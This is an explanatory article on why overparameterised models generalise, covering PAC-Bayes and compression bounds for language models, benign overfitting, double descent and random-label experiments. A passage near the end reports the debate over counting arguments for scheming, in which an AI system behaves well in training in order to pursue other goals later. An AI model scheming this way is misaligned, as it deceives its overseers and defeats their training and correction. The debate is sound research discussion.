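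With normally distributed disturbances, the information would be infinite from the first step on. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) reduces this problem by measuring the information between the model and each example separately. For the best slope, this information is 0.05 nats for the trip past one set of roadworks and 1.15 nats for the trip past three. The trip past three also has much more influence on its own prediction. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) still starts from these two bounds to analyse data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of examples.

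### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is its average cross-entropy on the tokens that came next. This loss has no upper limit, so the bounds above do not apply directly. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, which limits the loss on any single token.

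They then used the prior that favours short descriptions. Because tokens in a document depend on each other, each document counted as only one example, and they had to compress the models drastically. They trained a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in which a short list of numbers determined all changes to the 124 million randomly chosen starting weights. Its test loss is at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 bits for guessing uniformly, and its top prediction is wrong at most 96.4% of the time. On validation data its loss was 10.53 bits, and the text it generated was often ungrammatical.

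The paper concludes that larger models have better bounds, but the evidence is thin. The bounds for five model sizes from 124 to 849 million parameters all lie between 11.95 and 12.12 bits, with no steady trend, and the bounds on wrong predictions were better for smaller models. However, the researchers spent much less effort tuning the larger models.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses the number of tokens as the sample size, which is far larger than the number of documents. This allowed non-vacuous bounds for models as big as LLaMA2-70B, which the researchers compressed only by rounding each of its 70 billion parameters to a few bits. At 2 bits each, the parameters take up 140 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens of data, the square root in the bound, which multiplies the range of the loss, is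 then about 0.2.

The resulting guarantee is weaker. It bounds the model's loss on newly drawn next tokens for the contexts in the training data, but not its loss on new contexts. Still, an approximation of the bounded loss correlated at 0.98 with average accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes, so this loss appears to carry some information about ordinary performance.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened this type of bound. For a model with *N* parameters of *b* bits each, *D* training tokens and a vocabulary of *v* tokens, the bound on the gap is approximately

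$$C\ln v+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+q,\qquad C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2.$$

*C* is the size of the model in nats per training token, Σ measures how much the loss varies between tokens, and *q* is the loss added by rounding the parameters. The third term accounts for the loss added by mixing in uniform guesses. In the paper's example, with 20 tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, the total is about 1.8 nats per token. Training loss is about 2 nats, so test loss is at most 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for uniform guessing.

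The title's claim about scale needs some qualification. In tests on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, Σ and *q* fell as the models grew. But the first and third terms make up most of the bound, and they don't change if the number of bits and the ratio of parameters to tokens are held constant. To argue that these terms would fall too, Finzi and colleagues estimated how much information a model absorbs. For each training token, they subtracted the finished model's loss from the loss when the token first appeared in training. The sum of these differences is an upper limit on the information absorbed. It grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so the information per token shrinks with scale. At the sizes they tested, this limit was looser than the one from counting bits. They expect it to become tighter only at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

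*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts a model's active internal features (about 24,000 for GPT-2 Small) instead of its parameters.

| Source | Model | Bound on test loss | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues | Compressed GPT-2 | 12.12 bits | 15.62 bits |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Ordinary GPT-2 | 70.76 bits | 15.62 bits |
| Finzi and colleagues | Worked example, contexts from training only | 5.5 bits | 15.6 bits |
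| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | GPT-2 Small | 14.84 bits | 15.62 bits |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | Gemma-2B | 13.60 bits | 17.97 bits |

The 2026 bounds needed 200,000 calibration examples. With 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small rose to 20.11 bits and became vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives bounds for a later stage of training, in which models learn from tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

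Tight bounds are easier to get if developers keep the model fixed and search only for a good prompt. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, there are 50,000<sup>20</sup> possible 20-token prompts, so specifying one takes only 216 nats of information. With 10,000 scored examples, the best prompt's error rate is at most 10 percentage points above its rate on the sample, however thoroughly the developer searched. With 100 examples, the bound is vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses small samples by using priors that favour some prompts over others.

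### Whether uniform convergence can explain deep learning

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed cases where uniform convergence gives almost no guarantee even when the class is restricted to models that gradient descent actually finds. Theorists had hoped that this restriction would make the guarantees useful. In these cases, even if every classifier in the class also has a test error below some small ε, the guarantee on the gap is no better than 1 − ε.

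A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose each input has one signal coordinate, which equals its label of +1 or −1, and a million noise coordinates, which are normally distributed with variance 0.02. One step of gradient descent from zero on 10,000 examples gives weights proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. A prediction is correct when the classifier's score multiplied by the correct label is positive.

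On a new input, the signal contributes 10,000 to this result, and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 2,000. The classifier is wrong only if the noise falls more than five standard deviations below zero, which happens about three times in ten million. On a training input, the noise also matches its own copy in the weights, which adds another 20,000.

Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training sample, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a second sample that the source was equally likely to produce. On this second sample, the matching noise subtracts 20,000 and the result is about −10,000, so the classifier gets almost every answer wrong despite having almost no test error. Every sample has such a counterpart, so the largest difference between sample error and test error stays close to 1, even among the classifiers with low test error that training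 produces.

Nagarajan and Kolter's result concerns two-sided uniform convergence, which also counts errors that make a classifier look worse than it is. The error in this example is of that kind, whereas a developer worries about a sample that makes the classifier look better than it is. A one-sided bound would avoid the problem here, but only because we already know that every classifier in the reduced class has a low test error, which the bound was supposed to establish.

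A second objection comes from a classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learning in classification. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that there is no contradiction, because the theorem concerns whether a class is learnable for every possible source of data, and a particular method can do well on a particular source without uniform convergence. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), adds that uniform convergence may still work if developers use an explicit penalty such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

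Setting all the noise weights in the example to zero avoids the problem. The simplified classifier depends only on the sign of one weight, so there are two possible classifiers, and the bound for two classifiers and 10,000 examples is 1.5 points. The original classifier gives the same answer on nearly every new input, so it must be good too. Showing that the two agree takes a separate argument, and for a real network nobody knows in advance which weights to remove. Dziugaite and Roy use a similar approach to bound the error of a randomised network, as do Lotfi and colleagues for compressed networks. Their bounds show that a good simplified model exists, but do not fully explain why the original is even better.

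The person who replied to Garrabrant expected an explanation of this kind, and cited a proof by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Yingyu Liang that a realistic training method for three-layer networks learns any function that a somewhat smaller and smoother network could express. On that view, the large network is a way to learn a simpler function, and its enormous VC dimension matters little. The respondent hoped that someone would extend the proof to deeper networks. Theorists can also avoid uniform convergence by calculating test loss directly in solvable models, as they have done for minimum-norm solutions, which are the smallest parameters that fit the data exactly.

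### Loose bounds and wrong objectives

A loose bound is not evidence that training harmed the model. In Lotfi and colleagues' comparison, ordinary GPT-2 had by far the loosest bound (70.76 bits) but the best validation loss (4.35 bits). Choosing the model with the lowest bound would have given a validation loss of 10.53 bits.

A non-vacuous bound also doesn't rule out overfitting. With a bound of 16.1% and a measured error of 3.4%, test error could have more than quadrupled during further training without exceeding the bound. Held-out data gives a much tighter limit. Dziugaite and Roy's 10,000 test images limited the original networks' true error to about half a percentage point above the measured rate. Most of these bounds are therefore of little use to developers deciding when to stop training, and they mainly help explain why large networks generalise at all.

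All the bounds compare two averages of the same loss over data from the same source, so none of them protects against choosing the wrong objective. For the stroke model, the guarantee would apply to billing codes rather than to strokes themselves. In Maier and colleagues' terms, the bounds limit estimation error but not misspecification.

The language-model bounds have the same limit. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) found looser guarantees for the chat versions of LLaMA than for the base models, because fine-tuning for dialogue had made the chat models worse at predicting the next token of ordinary text. The bound does not measure dialogue quality, which the fine-tuning was meant to improve. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem and suggest that bounding the quality of the text a model generates may be more relevant than bounding its loss on text that people wrote.

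## Solvable models in which a perfect fit does little harm

In some simple models, theorists can calculate the test loss of a perfect fit instead of bounding it. Their results explain a picture that supporters of the stronger Goodhart law use to illustrate overfitting. It shows three models fitted to the same ten data points. The model with 4 parameters passes smoothly near the points. The model with 10 parameters passes through every point but takes extreme values elsewhere. The model with 10,000 parameters also passes through every point, yet stays smooth in between.

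All three models predict with a weighted sum of fixed features of the input, and training only sets the weights. A model with ten weights can fit ten points exactly in just one way, but a model with 10,000 weights can do so in infinitely many, so the result depends on which fit the training method finds.

### A spare input that absorbs the noise

Suppose each set of roadworks now delays a bus by one minute, and so does every ten kilometres of route. The operator has recorded two trips, each past one set of roadworks. The first covered 10 km and arrived 2 minutes late, exactly as expected. The second covered 11 km and would have been 2.1 minutes late, but other traffic added half a minute, so it arrived 2.6 minutes late.

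A model with two weights can fit the data exactly only by attributing the whole difference of 0.6 minutes to one extra kilometre, which gives a weight of 6 for distance and −4 for roadworks. For a 10 km trip past three sets of roadworks, it predicts an arrival 6 minutes early, when the right answer is 4 minutes late.

We can add a third input that has nothing to do with lateness, equal to 1 if the bus's fleet number is even and 0 if it is odd. The first bus was odd and the second even. The exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights has weights of about 0.98 for roadworks, 1.02 for distance and 0.50 for the fleet number. The fleet number's weight has absorbed the half minute of noise and left the other two almost correct. For the new trip, the model predicts that an odd bus will be 3.95 minutes late and an even one 4.45. The third input helps only because it differs between the two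 buses, but a model with thousands of irrelevant inputs will have many that differ.

### Why gradient descent picks the smallest weights

The weights −4, 6 and 0 still fit both trips exactly, and nothing in the training loss favours smaller weights. But in a linear model, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero always remain a combination of the two training inputs, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1.1, 1).

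Any two exact fits differ by a multiple of (1, −1, 0.1), because only changes in this direction leave both predictions the same. The direction is perpendicular to both training inputs, so gradient descent never moves the weights along it. By Pythagoras' theorem, every other exact fit is longer than the one gradient descent reaches. The gradient descent fit has a squared length of 2.25, compared with 52 for the weights −4, 6 and 0.

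*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result that gradient descent on squared error, started from zero with a small enough step size, converges to the smallest-norm solution, the least-squares fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. This is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to pick certain solutions among many that fit equally well. From any other starting point, gradient descent converges to the exact fit nearest to that point. If it began at −4, 6 and 0, which is already an exact fit, it would stay there.

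### Test loss on both sides of the peak

Hastie and colleagues calculate how well the smallest-norm solution predicts. In their simplest case, the inputs are independent with variance 1, the true relationship is linear, and the noise has variance σ². Let *r*² be the sum of the squared true weights, which measures the strength of the signal, and let γ = *p*/*n* be the number of parameters per training example. For large samples, the excess test loss above the noise floor approaches

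$$\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \text{if }\gamma<1,\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac1\gamma\right)+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \text{if }\gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

The terms in σ² come from fitting noise. The term in *r*² appears because *n* examples give information about the true weights in only *n* of the *p* directions, and the smallest-norm solution sets its components in the remaining directions to zero. The table uses a signal strength of 5 and a noise variance of 1. Its last column adds a ridge penalty on the sum of squared weights, using the best penalty strength for each row.

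| Parameters per example | Training loss | Excess from missed signal | Excess from fitted noise | Total excess | Total with best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Test loss peaks at one parameter per example, where only one set of weights fits every label. With more parameters, an exact fit is possible with smaller weights, so the noise raises test loss less. Researchers call this second fall in test loss double descent and have also found it in deep networks.

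In this example, though, the excess after the peak falls only to 3.47, at about 1.8 parameters per example, whereas a small model with half a parameter per example has an excess of 1. A model that always predicts zero has an excess of 5, and the model with ten parameters per example is barely better. Noise in the training data has little effect on that large model's predictions for new cases, but the model misses 90% of the signal.

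A large model can have lower test error than a small one if the small one leaves out useful inputs. Hastie and colleagues consider a case in which the observed inputs miss part of the signal, and the missing share shrinks as the model grows. If the missing share is 1/(1 + γ) for a model with γ parameters per example, and the signal and noise are the same as before, no model with fewer parameters than examples has lower test error than predicting zero. A model with five parameters per example does, with an excess error of about 4.6.

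The ridge penalty removes the peak. In the formula of Hastie and colleagues, the best penalty strength is σ²γ/*r*², which is 0.22 at 1.1 parameters per example, and it cuts the excess there from 10.45 to 1.98. The penalised model no longer fits its training data exactly. A developer would not know *r*² or σ², but Hastie and colleagues prove that, in large samples, a penalty chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation does as well as the best one. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to a ridge penalty. The peak therefore results from fitting without a penalty, and models of that size need not predict badly.

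### When a perfect fit costs almost nothing

In the table, a perfect fit does a lot of harm because all inputs matter equally. Real inputs are often related. Suppose that the outcome depends on one hidden quantity *z* with variance 1, and that each input equals *z* plus its own independent error, also with variance 1. For example, the operator might have thousands of traffic sensors that all measure the same congestion imprecisely.

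With 100 examples and 10,000 such inputs, the smallest-norm solution fits every label exactly, yet its excess test loss is only about 0.02 for the same signal strength and noise as before. With 10,000 independent inputs, it would be 4.96. As the number of inputs grows, the prediction for a new case with hidden value *z*<sub>0</sub> approaches

$$z_0\;\frac{\sum_i z_iy_i}{1+\sum_i z_i^2}.$$

This is the prediction that ridge regression on *z* itself would make with a small penalty, the 1 in the denominator. The penalty comes from the sensors' errors. Each training example has its own pattern of errors across the 10,000 sensors, and the model uses these patterns to fit the noise in the labels. A new case's pattern hardly matches any of the old ones, so the fitted noise barely affects its prediction. Hastie and colleagues study a version with several hidden quantities and find that, with many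 more parameters than examples, the best additional ridge penalty is zero even if the labels are noisy.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, work out when this happens in general. They describe the inputs by the variances λ<sub>1</sub> ≥ λ<sub>2</sub> ≥ … along the principal directions of the data, and count the low-variance directions in two ways:

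$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If all the directions after the first *k* have the same variance, both formulas simply count them. If a few of them dominate, the values are smaller. Let *k*\* be the smallest *k* for which *r*<sub>k</sub> is at least some constant multiple of *n*. Once the largest variance is scaled to 1, Bartlett and colleagues call the data benign if three ratios all go to zero as the sample grows:

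$$\frac{r_0}{n},\qquad \frac{k^*}{n},\qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}.$$

The first condition lets the model learn the signal from the available examples. The second keeps the number of important directions small, because noise fitted along them does harm. The third requires far more unimportant directions than examples, so that the noise can spread thinly.

In the sensor example, one direction has a variance of 10,001 and the other 9,999 each have a variance of 1. The three ratios are about 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and the last two add up to the excess of 0.02. With 10,000 independent inputs, *k*\* is 0 and the third ratio is still 0.01, so fitting the noise does little harm. But the first ratio is 100, which means the model has far too few examples to find the signal.

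Benign overfitting is fragile if the data distribution has infinitely many directions and stays fixed as the sample grows. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the variance along the *k*th direction falls as 1/(*k*<sup>α</sup> ln<sup>β</sup>(*k* + 1)), overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1. It is benign much more widely if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, and every direction has a little extra variance. The total extra variance must be small relative to the sample size, but not exponentially small.

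### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Developers who collect more data usually get more examples from the same source, each with the same number of inputs. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, therefore ask what happens to a training method as the number of examples from a fixed source grows without limit. They call overfitting benign if test loss approaches the lowest possible value, and catastrophic if test loss grows without limit or, for a classifier, reaches the error rate of random guessing. Overfitting is tempered if test loss settles between these extremes, at a finite value above the lowest possible one.

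Overfitting is tempered when a model predicts each new case by copying the label of the most similar training example. With enough data, that example is almost identical to the new case, but its label contains noise, so the excess test loss approaches σ². Joining data points with straight lines is also tempered. Fitting a polynomial with as many coefficients as points is catastrophic, like the ten-parameter model in the picture.

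Mallinar and colleagues find all three classes in kernel regression, which amounts to linear regression on a very large or infinite set of features that the statistician fixes in advance. If the variances of these features fall as *i*<sup>−α</sup> with α > 1, and there is no ridge penalty, then

$$\text{test loss}\;\to\;\alpha\sigma^2 .$$

The Laplace kernel, a common choice, has α = 1 + 1/*d* for data with *d* dimensions. With ten dimensions, a perfect fit to noisy labels therefore adds 10% of the noise variance to the test error, however much data there is. If the variances fall faster than any power, as they do for the Gaussian kernel, the overfitting is catastrophic. Any fixed positive ridge penalty makes the fit benign. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but its results agreed closely with simulations.

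Neural networks that fit noisy labels exactly look tempered too. Mallinar and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which they had flipped some of the labels at random. When the networks fitted every label, their test error levelled off above zero as the training set grew, and it was higher when more labels were wrong. Networks whose training was stopped at the best moment were close to benign.

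"Benign" means something different here than it does for a Goodhart effect. Mallinar and colleagues classify methods by the test error they approach as the data grows without limit, while Majka and El-Mhamdi classify what happens to the target as someone optimises the proxy further. A training run's test loss can fall and then rise before the run ends in tempered overfitting. That is a strong Goodhart effect in the looser sense of the term, but the damage is limited.

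### Learning early and overfitting late

Mallinar and colleagues show such a run by training a small network to predict labels that had a mean of 1 and a noise variance of 1 for every input. Training and test loss fell together until test loss was close to its minimum. Once training loss fell below the noise variance, the network could reduce it further only by fitting noise, and test loss rose for the rest of the run.

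In the sensor example, gradient descent fits the noise later because it learns fastest along directions in which the training inputs vary most. The hidden quantity affects every sensor in every example, whereas each example has its own pattern of sensor errors. If there are far more sensors than examples, gradient descent learns the hidden quantity about *n* + 1 times as fast as it fits the noise. The number of steps needed to learn the hidden quantity hardly depends on *n*, but the number needed to fit the noise grows in proportion to *n*.

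With 10,000 sensors, stopping early makes little difference because fitting the noise is almost harmless. With 200 sensors and 100 examples, a perfect fit would add about 1 to the test loss. Stopping in the long interval between learning the pattern and fitting the noise would avoid nearly all of that increase.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, find the same scaling in image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. If it minimised its training loss exactly, it could only reproduce its training images. Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third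 of its distance to the second nearest.

Image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training photographs. Copying began after about 300 steps per photograph, so a network trained on 1,000 photographs would start to copy at around 300,000 steps, and one trained on 10,000 at around three million. A network trained on fewer than about 330 photographs would start copying before it produced good images. Test loss began to rise before copies appeared, so a developer who looked only for copies would notice overfitting late.

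Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying began later with larger training sets even when they used every photograph at every training step, so the delay does not arise only because the network sees each photograph less often. Wider networks reached good quality sooner and also began copying sooner.

In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) analyse networks that can learn their own features, on data whose labels depend on one hidden direction of the input. They use an approximation that becomes exact for a simplified version of the network. Early in training, the network learns the hidden direction, and training and test loss fall together. In a long middle period, test loss stays roughly constant while the gap between training and test loss grows slowly. After a time proportional to the number of neurons, the network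 starts to fit the noise, and its test loss rises until it matches that of a method with fixed features. They call this last stage "feature unlearning".

In Montanari and Urbani's analysis, larger networks overfit later when the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of neurons. This need not contradict the result for diffusion models, because Bonnaire and colleagues also made networks wider without adding data. Neither result implies that making a network larger is enough to delay overfitting.

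### What zero training loss leaves undecided

The table of independent inputs shows a clear Goodhart effect between 0.5 and 1.1 parameters per example. Training loss falls from 0.5 to 0 while excess test loss rises about tenfold, so a developer who chose the model's size by training loss would choose badly. Beyond one parameter per example, every model has a training loss of zero, but the excess test losses in the table range from 3.5 to 10.45. Training loss can no longer be used to rank these models, or to rank the many exact fits possible within each model.

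In Strathern's wording, this is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, because training loss can no longer distinguish between the tied models. Minimising training loss can still reduce test loss, though. In the sensor example, it reduces the excess test loss from 5 to 0.02. The effect on test loss depends on the rule that selects among the tied models.

That rule may be a poor one. Suppose the bus operator records an even fleet number as 0.01 instead of 1. The third weight would now have to be about 50 to absorb the half minute of noise, which would add a lot to the norm. The smallest-norm solution instead becomes −3.90 for roadworks, 5.90 for distance and 0.98 for the fleet number, and the prediction for the new trip changes from 3.95 minutes late to 5.8 minutes early. Gradient descent still starts from zero and reaches zero training loss, and only the scale of an irrelevant input has changed.

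Held-out data can still distinguish between models with the same training loss. Hastie and colleagues derive a formula that gives the leave-one-out error of the smallest-norm solution from a single fit instead of *n* fits.

### From linear models to networks

Linear models describe some very wide networks well. In what theorists call lazy training, a network has so many parameters that training barely moves any of them. Its predictions then change almost linearly with the parameters, and gradient descent approximately finds the smallest parameter change that fits the data. Hastie and colleagues also proved that the formula for independent inputs still holds when random inputs pass through a layer of random weights and a suitable nonlinear function.

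Most practical networks also learn which features to use. Hastie and colleagues warn that this could significantly change how a perfect fit behaves. Bartlett and colleagues note that their theorem does not strictly apply even to lazy networks, because their features are not built from the independent components it requires. The numbers in the table are therefore not forecasts for networks.

Researchers also disagree about how much new theory these effects require. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that older theory already explains them. The linear models give this view some support. Ridge regression gives the smallest-norm solution as its penalty shrinks to zero, and statisticians have long interpreted a ridge penalty as a prior belief that small weights are more likely. PAC-Bayes bounds also depend on how well a model agrees with a prior, not on how many parameters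 it has. Hastie and colleagues trace the argument that errors in the inputs act like a penalty to work by Webb in 1994 and Bishop in 1995.

Montanari and Urbani are more cautious, and doubt that a preference for some simple kind of model can always summarise what a training method does. In their two-layer networks, gradient descent does favour simple models, but only if the initial weights are small enough, and the preference fades as training continues. To predict such a network's test loss, one would need to know its initial weights and when training stopped, as well as its parameter count and training loss.

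## Experiments that drive a network's training loss to zero

Deep networks can reach zero training error even when the labels are random and have no relation to the inputs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They then gave every training image a random label and retrained the same networks with the same settings.

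### True labels and random labels

The table gives their results without weight decay or altered copies of the images. Guessing gets 10% of test images right.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 100% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
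| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 100% | 52.39% | 10.48% |

The networks took longer to fit the random labels than the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. They could even fit images made of random noise.

Experiments with random labels show that training can reach models complex enough to memorise the whole dataset. One explanation for good test results had been that training in effect chooses only among simple models. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) works out what this would imply for random labels. Simple models have a small generalisation gap, and test error on random labels is bound to be high, so training error should have been high too, but it was almost zero. An explanation of why training finds better models on real data therefore has to take the data into account.

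Explicit regularisation doesn't explain why Inception generalises. Zhang and colleagues found that random crops and weight decay raised its test accuracy by only about three points, to 89.05%, and that weight decay did not stop it from fitting random labels. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had learned the pattern in the remaining labels and memorised the random ones.

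The choice of architecture mattered much more. All three networks fitted the true labels perfectly, yet their test accuracies differed by up to 33 percentage points. Inception and AlexNet detect the same local patterns all over an image, while the fully connected network treats every pixel as a separate input. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. A convolutional network with 269,722 parameters reached 92% test accuracy, and a linear model with 298,369 parameters reached 49%, both with perfect training accuracy.

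When two models use different features and both fit the training data exactly, the one with larger weights can have the lower test error. Zhang and colleagues calculated the exact fits with the smallest weight norm for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The fit to raw pixels had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they transformed the images with a standard set of filters, the norm rose to 390 and the error halved to 0.6%.

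### Networks trained to fail

Random labels change the data, so they leave open whether a network could fit the true labels perfectly and still fail on new images. Huang and colleagues found such networks by deliberately training for failure. Let *p* be the probability that a network gives to the correct label. Their "poisoned" loss is

$$(1-\beta)\,\underbrace{\mathrm{mean}(-\log p)}_{\text{training set}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\mathrm{mean}(-\log(1-p))}_{\text{poison set}}.$$

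The training loss has two terms. The first is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is low when the network assigns little probability to the correct labels in a separate poison set, drawn from the same source as the training data. A large enough network can make both terms nearly zero.

On a toy problem with two classes of points arranged in spirals, ordinary training reached 98.5% test accuracy. The poisoned networks fitted the training points almost perfectly but scored below 53% on the test set, where guessing would give 50%. Huang and colleagues found such bad solutions close to every point they checked along the path of ordinary training.

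Two networks trained on photographs of house numbers started from the same initial weights and both reached 100% training accuracy, but the ordinary one got 97.1% of test images right and the poisoned one got 28.2%. The poisoned network's result is very bad, though still clearly better than the 10% expected from picking one of ten digits at random. People often quote these numbers as if they applied to neural networks in general, but they describe two networks trained on one kind of image.

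Huang and colleagues' explanation is that good solutions occupy far more of the parameter space than poor ones. In a poorly generalising network, the boundary between classes runs very close to the training points, so a small change to the weights misclassifies some of them. The region of low training loss around such a solution is therefore narrow. In many dimensions, a small difference in width makes an enormous difference in volume. With 270,000 parameters, a region 10% wider in every direction has about 10<sup>11,000</sup> times the volume. For the house numbers, Huang and colleagues estimated that the regions around good solutions were at least 10<sup>10,000</sup> times larger than those around poor ones.

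The exact figure isn't very reliable. They estimated each volume from 3,000 random directions by raising the width in each direction to the power of the number of parameters, so the few widest directions determine the estimate. They also acknowledge that no known definition of volume stays the same when the parameters are rescaled. But another of their experiments supports the general idea. They trained one network with 13 different methods, two of which do not follow the gradient, and every version generalised much better than the linear model. The preference for good solutions therefore doesn't depend on a particular training method.

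This preference can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues arranged points in rings so that a circle could separate the classes only by passing very close to many points. Training produced irregular boundaries that were far from most points and missed the circular pattern.

### What counting functions can predict

The minefield experiment later became part of a dispute about AI safety. Joe Carlsmith had written a report on scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. He discussed the argument that training is more likely to produce a schemer because many possible goals would lead to scheming, while only a few specific goals would make a system behave well without it. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would predict that networks always overfit, because far more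 functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and generalise.

One example is a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999 from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function picked at random from all those that fit the 992 problems would have about a one in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup> chance of getting more than half of the remaining problems right. Trained networks nevertheless generalise to new problems.

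Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle.

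Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings instead of functions, because training searches over settings and many settings can produce the same function. Suppose a program has 100 bits. A simple rule uses 20 of them and leaves 80 free, so 2<sup>80</sup> programs implement the rule. A program that memorises uses 50 bits for the training answers and 40 for arbitrary answers to new questions, which leaves 10 free. Memorising functions outnumber the rule 2<sup>40</sup> to one, but only 2<sup>50</sup> programs memorise. A randomly chosen program that fits the data is therefore about a billion times more likely to implement the rule than to memorise.

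On this view, counting correctly predicts that networks generalise, and the parody's failure has no bearing on counting arguments for scheming. But Hubinger said that nobody understands the parameter space of real networks well enough to count in it effectively. Belrose replied that a sound version of the argument would use the actual distribution of initial weights, and that she wouldn't call this a counting argument.

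Carlsmith defended a looser version, arguing that someone who knew nothing about how gradient descent chooses among solutions would have been right to take overfitting seriously as a possibility, even though it turned out to be uncommon. The later evidence bears on scheming only if whatever makes networks generalise also works against schemers. If networks generalise because of a preference for simplicity, for instance, one would have to show that schemers are less simple.

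For overfitting, the experiments show that counting every function equally gives the wrong answer, as Belrose and Pope say. But the minefield experiment, which they cite in support, also fits Hubinger's position, because it suggests that bad solutions are plentiful but take up little of the parameter space. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a position between the two, accepting a count as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from the way training selects models.

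A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay objected that networks avoid overfitting only because researchers spent years finding ways to prevent it. Zhang and colleagues' results are partial evidence against this, since their networks generalised with every explicit penalty turned off. But researchers had also designed the architectures, and Inception did far better than the fully connected network.

Belrose and Pope overstate some of their other evidence. They cite John Miller and colleagues for the claim that training performance predicts test performance, but that work compared accuracy on one test set with accuracy on another. They also write that wider networks never generalise worse than narrow ones, at least if developers adjust the initial weights and step sizes to the width. Wider networks sometimes do generalise worse when the labels are noisy and developers use ordinary settings.

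### Test error that peaks and falls again

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named the double-descent curve that the linear models in the previous section also follow. They fitted a network to 10,000 MNIST digits, keeping the first layer's weights fixed at random values. As the number of random features this layer computes grew, test error fell and then rose. At 10,000 features, just enough for an exact fit, the network classified no better than chance. With more features, its error dropped below the earlier minimum.

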